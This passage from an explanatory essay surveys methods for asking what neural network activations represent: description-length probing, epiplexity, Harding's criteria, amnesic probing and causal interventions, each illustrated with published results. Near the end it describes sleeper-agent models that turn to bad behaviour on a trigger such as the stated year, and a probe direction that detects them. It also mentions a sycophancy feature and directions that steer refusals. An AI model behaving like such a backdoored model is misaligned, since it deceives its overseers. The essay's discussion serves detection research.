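Voita and Titov also divide the length of an online code into bits for the labels and bits for the probe. A probe trained on all 16 images gives each correct label a probability of 9/10, so someone who already had that probe could send the labels in 2.43 bits. The remaining 4.50 bits are for the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret of the code and treats it as the counterpart of the bits Alice uses when she sends the weights explicitly.

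A code much shorter than the labels' entropy shows that the activations carry information about the property, for the same reason that a low probe loss does. In the earlier two-bit example, a linear probe doesn't shorten the code, but Alice could use a probe with a hidden layer instead. Its extra weights make the description longer, but with enough labels the probe saves more bits than the weights add.

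### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo in 2020, using the part-of-speech tags and random tags from Hewitt and Liang's control task. The training set had about 950,000 words and 45 tags, so the uniform code takes more than 5,000 kilobits. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags, with code lengths in kilobits.

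| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, because a word's random tag never changes, whereas its part of speech can depend on the sentence. But the random tags took far more bits to encode, since the probe had to learn them word by word. The method behind the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. When the probe was trained on the network's first layer, 55 and 35 units remained in the probe's two hidden layers with real tags, and 272 and 260 with random ones.

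Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real tags in eight of the ten settings and lower in the other two, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and lower with another (97.38 against 97.48), while the code was always shorter for the first layer.

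The added stability was mainly in these comparisons, since accuracy on the real tags also varied little, from 93.5 to 93.7 per cent on the word vectors. The choice of probe did affect code length, and the online code for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits. Code length still gave a consistent order because the gaps between real and random tags were large.

The online code sums the probe's losses across blocks, so it can't separate missing information from a poor probe fit, the two sources of high loss that Zhu and Rudzicz distinguished.

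### Trading accuracy against complexity

Description length adds the bits needed to encode the probe to the bits needed to encode the labels, so it fixes how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complex probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on the same activations and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises how easily probes can extract the property.

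They measured complexity in several ways, including how accurately a probe of the same design could memorise shuffled labels. Their results show why simplicity alone is a bad criterion. With the simplest linear probes, vectors that merely identified the word performed best, ahead of BERT's. Looking up each word's tag in a dictionary was 86 per cent accurate in English. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the word-identity vectors and fastText beat BERT with linear probes of any complexity.

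Pimentel and colleagues concluded that labelling single words was too easy a test, so they had probes reconstruct the grammatical tree of each sentence. On this task, BERT's area in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word-identity vectors. In Marathi, BERT was still slightly behind fastText, at 0.25 compared with 0.27.

Pimentel and Cotterell reached a different conclusion about the easy task using Bayesian mutual information, their measure of how much an activation improves the predictions of a reader who has learned from N examples. In the 16-image example, a reader without the activation always loses 1 bit per label. A reader with the activation loses 0.42 bits after four images, so the Bayesian information is 0.58 bits. After all 16 images, the information is 0.85 bits. When they plotted this quantity against N, the models differed even on part-of-speech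 tagging, provided that N was small. On a harder English task, labelling the grammatical relations between words, BERT and similar models gave negative information when N was small, because probes overfitted their many dimensions, while fastText gave positive information.

### Rankings that depend on the amount of data

The length of an online code is the area under a learning curve, which plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples it has learned from. If the curves of two layers cross, the size of the dataset can determine which layer has the shorter code. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) found this in ELMo. The code for parts of speech was 12 per cent shorter from the word vectors than from the first layer with 461 examples, but 76 per cent longer with 474,838.

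An artificial example of theirs has a similar reversal. One representation is a copy of a yes-or-no label that is sometimes wrong. The other is a string of random bits, and the label is determined by whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Suppose the copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the string has 100 bits. Alice needs 0.47 bits per label with the copy, however many labels she sends. An ideal learner using the string needs about 100 bits in total to identify the subset, and no more bits for the labels after that. The copy therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the string does beyond that.

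With enough text, Voita and Titov's comparison of real and random tags would probably reverse in the same way on the word vectors, giving the random tags the shorter code. New words become rarer as a text gets longer, so the number of bits per word needed to encode random tags keeps falling. For real tags, that number doesn't fall to zero, because some words are ambiguous without their context.

Whitney and colleagues therefore propose measures that don't depend on the size of the dataset. The researcher chooses an acceptable loss ε and adds up only the loss above it:

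surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. A simpler version counts the examples needed to reach ε. With 461 examples and ε = 0.1, no layer of ELMo had reached the target, so the method gave only lower bounds. With the larger dataset, the first layer reached it after 237,967 examples and the word vectors had still not done so.

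Whitney and colleagues say that the surplus is finite when ε is the lowest achievable loss, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it usually grows without limit. The 16-image example supports Pimentel and Cotterell. Its lowest achievable loss is zero, but the probe's predictions never become completely certain, so the surplus keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of images. If ε is 0.1 bits, the surplus stops growing once the probe has seen 13 images in each state of the unit.

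The choice of ε can also reverse the ranking. For ε = 0.5, the unreliable copy has no surplus and the string has a surplus of about 50 bits. For ε = 0.1, the copy's surplus is infinite and the string's is about 90 bits. An engineer can choose ε according to how accurate a system has to be, but no such requirement determines the right ε for deciding what a layer represents. The number of labels a researcher has collected is irrelevant to that choice.

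### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use description length to define epiplexity, the learnable structure in a dataset. Among the programs that can run within a time limit T, they select the one that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining term, which measures what stays unpredictable, is their time-bounded entropy.

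They prove that the output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. They also trained models to predict cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that change according to a fixed rule. One rule was so regular that it produced little of either quantity. Another produced mostly unpredictable patterns, and a third produced a mixture of noise and learnable structure. Over 99 per cent of the information in a collection of small images was unpredictable. Web text had more epiplexity than the images or a collection of chess games.

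Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with little compute by taking the area under a model's loss curve and above its final loss. In the 16-image example, this area corresponds to the 4.50 bits attributed to the probe. Finzi and colleagues warn that this subtraction is a heuristic. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and typically gives a figure several times smaller.

Epiplexity measures data, not the content of activations. Finzi and colleagues describe it as the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content". *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) similarly cautions that the information a model absorbs, as defined by a related measure, is "not semantic or representation-level information".

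Some recent work applies the idea to internal states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines an agent's epiplexity as the mutual information between its state and the hidden structure of its environment. This definition has the earlier problem that mutual information places no limit on the reader. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, train image networks to increase an approximation of the epiplexity of their activations given the image. They prove that two sets of activations can have the same score even though a linear probe classifies perfectly from one set and at chance from the other. The score therefore doesn't determine whether dogs are easy to detect from a layer's activations.

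Testing whether activations represent dogs requires labels. Finzi and colleagues also define conditional epiplexity, for programs that predict one variable from another. Here, the programs could predict a label Z from an activation h. But low conditional epiplexity would not show that h represents Z, because it is also near zero when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The time-bounded entropy would have to be low as well. Their sum is the length of the shortest code for the labels, including the probe, within a time limit. Applied to activations in this way, epiplexity becomes another version of description-length probing, and a researcher still has to choose the labels.

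### Shorter than what?

A requirement on description length needs a reference code, and the uniform code is too easy to beat. In Voita and Titov's experiment, even the codes for random tags were 7 to 19 times shorter than the uniform code. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model of time series, holds that a selective probe should not beat the uniform code on control labels. By that standard, none of Voita and Titov's probes would pass. The uniform code is also a poor reference when labels are uneven. If only 1 per cent of images show dogs, Alice can compress the labels twelvefold by exploiting that rarity, without using the activations. A code that uses the activations should at least be shorter than one based only on how common each label is.

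Another possible reference is the code from the raw input. Whitney and colleagues recommend something similar, setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw input. With this reference, a layer would not count as representing dogs just because it passed the pixels on. But like the random-network baseline, it would exclude average brightness even if the network used it. The two codes may also need different kinds of probe, for example one that reads a whole sentence and one that reads a single vector, in which case the comparison would be partly between probes.

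Comparing against the code from an untrained network avoids that difficulty, since the same probe can be used on both networks. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose context layers had random weights, on seven language tasks. For parts of speech, the online code from the first layer was 192 kilobits with training and 294 without. For coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the second layer of the trained network had a shorter online code than that of the untrained one (55 kilobits against 65) but a longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3). By this standard, the trained layer would represent coreference under the online code but not under the variational code.

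### Gerrymandered properties

One might hope that description length would at least exclude artificial contents, such as "dog on a weekday or fox at the weekend". It does exclude this one if the activations contain no trace of the day. But it favours others that are just as artificial. For the dog-and-fox unit and its 1,000 images, the counting probe gives these lengths when it updates after every image:

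| Labels | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|
| Dog or not | 415 |
| Dog or fox, or neither | 353 |
| Activates the unit or not | 18 |

The content with the shortest code is the one that makes misrepresentation impossible. "Dog or fox" also has a shorter code than "dog", and it still saves more bits when the baseline is a code based on how common each label is (647 against 556).

Description length can favour "dog" in a layer with more than one relevant unit. Suppose one unit detects dogs perfectly and another detects foxes. A linear probe needs one non-zero weight for "dog" and two for "dog or fox". If each non-zero weight takes 10 bits to encode, the code for "dog" is 10 bits shorter, whereas linear usable information was the same share of the total for both. Now suppose the first unit instead detects any member of the dog family, so that the layer contains the same information in a different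 arrangement. "Dog or fox" then needs one weight, and "dog" needs two, because the probe has to subtract the fox unit from the family unit.

This difference between the layers is real, and a researcher might reasonably describe the second as organised around the dog family. But it doesn't determine which responses are mistakes, because the kennel's network could still use the second layer to find dogs by performing the same subtraction.

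The result also depends on counting non-zero weights. A prior that penalises large weights would instead favour properties that the layer marks with large numbers, since a probe can read those properties with small weights. Pimentel and colleagues object to description length because a researcher can always "hack" the prior to make a preferred probe look simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. "Grue" looks contrived in English, but in a language with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" would need the longer definition.

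The standard defence comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, however long the string. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length objectives for transformers that are optimal in a similar long-run sense. But the constant can easily exceed the 10 bits that separated "dog" from "dog or fox", and more data would not widen that 10-bit gap if both sets of labels were perfectly predictable.

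The number of bits needed to send a single label, like the pointwise score, identifies errors only relative to the labels Alice is sending. Once the counting probe has seen all 1,000 images, the label for another fox that activates the unit takes 2.7 bits to send if it is "not a dog" and 0.04 bits if it is "dog or fox".

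## Whether the network uses the information

Probe accuracy, usable information and description length all measure what a reader could extract from an activation. A researcher can calculate them without running the rest of the network. Many philosophers and interpretability researchers therefore add a causal requirement, that an activation represents a property only if the network uses the information the activation carries about it. They want representations to explain behaviour, and information the network doesn't use, such as the grass direction that the output weights cancelled, can't explain it.

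Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of principle in theories of content. Information principles derive a state's content from its causes, and use principles derive it from its effects. Probing relies on information principles, though researchers sometimes supplement it with an intervention, as they did with Othello-GPT.

Causal tracing picks out activations almost entirely by how the network uses them to produce its output. In 2022, Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the answer changed, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring back "Paris", apart from those just before the output. The method doesn't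 check whether the activations it picks out correlate with where things are.

Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information-based nor use-based principles of representation are enough. Information-based principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based principles work better for such concepts but often leave it indeterminate what a state represents.

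### Harding's three criteria

Harding combines information and use, and specifies experiments to test for them. A chosen layer divides a network into an upstream part, which produces the activation, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. The pattern of activations over the inputs in the network's task represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about Z.
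- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation, not as a complete definition. Chalmers regards the misrepresentation criterion as a test that any theory of content should pass, since it doesn't help determine what the content is.

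A layer meets the information criterion if some probe predicts Z well on new inputs. Use is harder to test, because a researcher can read every weight in the downstream part without learning how it handles a property such as part of speech. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the downstream part might decode the property. Harding provisionally suggests that, to be a plausible stand-in, a successful probe should also be linear, and no smaller probe of the same type should do as well. Control tasks can help rule out probes that memorise a tag for every word. Such a probe is a poor model of the later layers if they could not plausibly work that way.

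To test use, the researcher alters an activation h with what Harding calls an ablate intervention, a. It has to satisfy two conditions:

H( g_Z(a(h)) ) > H( g_Z(h) ), for every successful stand-in g_Z for Z

D_KL( g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h)) ) ≈ 0, for every successful stand-in g_Y for every other property Y

H is the entropy of a probe's output, and D_KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. So every probe for Z must become less certain, while probes for everything else must give nearly the same output as before. The network uses the information if this change makes its output worse "in an expected way".

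Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention on grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using information about number. If the model instead switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the intervention must have disturbed something else.

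For misrepresentation, Harding defines a correct intervention, which moves every stand-in's output closer to the true label, again without changing other properties. An activation misrepresents Z if this change improves the network's output in an expected way. This test can show that a particular activation is wrong, which an average over many inputs cannot.

### Testing the "waltzes" explanation

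In Harding's example, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose probes on a middle layer give "verb" a probability of 0.9 and "noun" 0.1. Since the true label is "noun", the divergence between the label and each probe's output is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits.

The researcher adjusts the activation until the probes give "noun" a probability of 0.9, which reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. The outputs of other probes, such as those for the word's number and for the part of speech of "danced", should hardly change. The researcher then runs the rest of BERT on the adjusted activation. If the probability of "grammatical" rises from, say, 0.2 to 0.8, the original activation misrepresented the word, which helps explain the wrong classification. If the probes had already given "noun" the highest probability,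 or if the adjustment made no difference to the classification, misrepresentation at this layer would not explain the error.

The test also separates misrepresentation from a lack of representation. If the layer carried no information about part of speech in any sentence, its activation for "waltzes" would not misrepresent the word as a verb.

As a definition of misrepresentation, though, the test leaves out false contents that don't make the output worse. If two mistakes inside a network cancel out and the answer is right, correcting only one of them makes the output worse, so neither counts as a misrepresentation. Harding accepts that acting on an incorrect representation usually, but not always, lowers performance. The result also depends on how the researcher scores outputs. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital. Correcting a state that still represents Warsaw as the capital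 would lower a model's score at predicting text by people who haven't heard the news. It seems better to treat an improved output as evidence of misrepresentation than to define misrepresentation by it.

### Removing grammar from BERT

An early and influential experiment on use came from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. Their method trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the direction the probe relies on. For a single direction w, the new activation is

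h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A new probe may still detect the property in what remains, so the researchers repeated the procedure until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting directions might harm BERT regardless of what information they held, so a control deleted the same number of random directions. The layer has 768 dimensions. With nothing deleted, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly, which was easy because each word was visible in the input.

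| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
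| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points, far more than random removal did. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87).

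The missing correlation is weak evidence alone, because with six properties only a nearly perfect correlation would have been significant. The size of the effect also exactly follows the number of directions removed. For grammatical relations, removing random directions accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether BERT used them. The comparison between phrase boundaries and parts of speech is more convincing, because removing random directions accounts for little of the loss from removing the 12 part-of-speech tags.

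Even the finding about phrase boundaries depends on whether the input words are masked. BERT learned by predicting masked words. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.82 and 1.52 points respectively, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random removal. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information, in which case the last layer only retains what is left over.

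### What reaches the output

Another way to look for unused information is to check whether it reaches the network's output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained linear probes on the models' activations and on the scores each model gave to possible first words of its answer. These are the results for LLaVA-7B.

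| Property of the object asked about | Chance (%) | Best layer's activation (%) | Scores for "yes" and "no" (%) | Highest scores, two per layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 81 | 14 | 79 |
| Shape | 33 | 100 | 34 | 96 |
| Material | 50 | 80 | 52 | 71 |
| Size | 50 | 85 | 55 | 77 |

The last column uses the highest-scoring words, twice as many as the network has layers (66 to 82, depending on the model). The results were similar for the number of other objects in the scene. Probes' estimates of that number were off by an average of 0.66 objects using the best layer, 1.78 using the two answer scores and 1.17 using the larger set, compared with 2.00 for the baseline.

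The scores for "yes" and "no" carry almost no information about the sphere's material, so the network seems not to use this information to answer. But the material can be read from the scores of words that the model was very unlikely to say. Whether the network uses the information therefore depends on what counts as its output. Under Harding's criterion, use is relative to a particular task, which here is answering yes or no.

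The result is still only suggestive evidence about whether the network uses the information, because Fedzechkina and colleagues probed the output scores and did not intervene on the network. Every question named the object's shape, so the high figures for shape could come from the text instead of the picture. To find out whether the answer depends on material, someone would have to change the information about material inside the network and see whether "yes" became "no".

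### Side effects and back-ups

It is difficult to change one property without disturbing others when their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two units with values x and y. A probe for dogs reads x, and a probe for grass reads 0.6x + 0.8y. For a photograph with the activation (2, 1), both readings are 2. Deleting the dog direction gives (0, 1), which reduces the dog reading to 0 and the grass reading to 0.8. If the network's output changes, the change to either property could be responsible.

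The activation (0, 2.5) also removes the dog reading and keeps the grass reading at 2, so it satisfies both of Harding's conditions. But it lies 2.5 units from the original activation, whereas simple deletion moves the activation only 2 units. Holding more properties fixed may require moving the activation further, which makes it more likely to end up at a value that no real photograph would produce. The downstream layers may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to dogs.

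Harding criticizes the method behind amnesic probing for removing only information that linear probes can detect, so a non-linear probe may still recover the property. Harding also considers the method more drastic than necessary, because it makes linear probes as uncertain as possible when Harding's test requires only that they become less certain. A smaller change would disturb other properties less. Harding suggests finding one by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the outputs of probes for other properties. Researchers can also compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, or test only inputs that have one of two correlated properties without the other, such as dogs on sand.

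These precautions don't help when an intervention has no effect. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that information is unused. A network may hold it in several places. If two units detect dogs and the next layer needs only one to be active, silencing just one changes nothing, even though the network relies on the pair. Repeated probing can find extra copies in the same activation, but not copies that reach the output by another route.

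Activation patching avoids some of these problems by replacing information instead of deleting it. The researcher replaces the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes to fit the other input, the substituted part was enough to change it. However, Harding points out that the method assumes the network represented the other input correctly. A researcher who tries to correct BERT's representation of "waltzes" with the activation for another noun will learn little if BERT also misrepresented that noun as a verb.

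### When the causal test becomes trivial

Some researchers use interventions to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that the kennel's network detects whether an animal has a canine face and whether it has a red coat, then outputs "dog" if it has the face without the coat. The researcher runs the algorithm on one photograph but gives "canine face" the value it has for a second photograph, and makes the corresponding swap in the network's activations. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

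To make the swap, the researcher needs to know which part of the activation corresponds to "canine face". An alignment map converts the activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. After swapping those coordinates, the researcher reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

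Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs produce different activations, which is true of almost every layer of a language model. Another is, roughly, that a layer has activations leading to every possible output.

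If every photograph has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the photograph and compute whether the animal has a canine face. After the swap, the reversed map can produce whatever activation makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The intervention then changes the output exactly as predicted, even though the map has done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

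Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen, using a task in which a language model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. In a replication of an earlier experiment on judging whether pairs of items are equal, non-linear maps scored above 80 per cent on random networks.

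Researchers using causal tests must therefore choose how much to restrict the map, as they do with probes. A linear map may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but an unrestricted map will find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. This suggests comparing the maps needed for trained and untrained networks, but the comparison requires a measure of complexity, and description length has problems as such a measure.

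The result means that a successful intervention is evidence about the network only if the method could have failed. Testing the method on a random network is a good way to check this. The result doesn't discredit every intervention, because adding a fixed direction to an activation leaves much less room for the researcher's method to compute the answer itself.

### Does use settle the content?

Suppose both the kennel's network and the wildlife camera's report a target exactly when the dog-and-fox unit is active. Forcing the unit off for all 1,000 images lowers the kennel's accuracy from 91 to 60 per cent and the camera's from 93 to 50, so both networks use the unit. But this intervention removes information about "dog" and about "dog or fox" together, and no intervention on a single on-off unit can remove one and keep the other. Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate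 which property the activations represent.

The correct intervention gives a more definite result. When a fox activates the unit, moving it towards "not a dog" means turning it off. This improves the kennel's output and makes the camera's worse, so only the kennel's unit misrepresents the fox as a dog. Shea's theory leads to the same conclusion, and on both accounts the difference between the units comes from the task. Harding stipulates the task, and says the three criteria don't by themselves fix a determinate content.

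Facts about how the network uses a unit can still help narrow down what the unit represents. If a later layer in the kennel's network subtracts the activation of a red-coat unit, turning the first unit off for a fox doesn't improve the output, which counts against describing the first unit's response as a mistake about dogs. But knowing the complete causal role would not always settle the question, because a later layer that treats dogs and foxes alike has the same role whether we describe it as responding to both animals or as misclassifying one as the other.

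A state can also affect behaviour without having the content that its effect suggests. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a stroke might change how a frog snaps at prey, but not because the damage represents anything. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. The feature may be a disposition to flatter, which a system can have without any concept of sycophancy. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who searched a model's layers for the direction that best steered it towards or away from refusing requests. Successful steering shows that refusals depend on something along that direction, but not whether the direction stands for harm in the request or only makes a refusal more likely.

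Testing a wider range of a state's effects leaves fewer contents that fit them all. After researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is consistent with a state whose content is that the tower is in Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "Eiffel Tower", which fits better with a one-way link from the tower's name to text about Rome.

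### Uses for idle information

Some researchers have good reason to call information a representation even if the network doesn't use it. Baker and colleagues give the example of transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained for one purpose to another. The engineers need the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network relied on it. Similarly, brain activity that reflects an intended movement without driving any muscle could be ideal for controlling a robotic arm. But use may matter even here, because research on macaques suggests that the patterns that work best for such devices are largely ones the brain already produces.

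Information in a network's activations may be enough for detection even if the network doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until they meet a trigger, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2024. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used the average difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" as a direction. Projecting new activations onto this direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The detector is useful even if the model never uses that direction. Unused information can also do harm, since anyone who sees enough of a model's output scores may learn details of a private picture that aren't in the model's answer.

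None of these purposes requires the original network to misrepresent anything. If the kennel's network doesn't use an activation's information about grass, correcting that information can't improve its output, so Harding's test will never find a misrepresentation of grass. Engineers could train a new output layer to find lawns from the same activations. The new network might then label a photograph of a green carpet as a lawn, and its activation would misrepresent the carpet as grass, even though the photograph produced exactly the same activation before the new layer was added.
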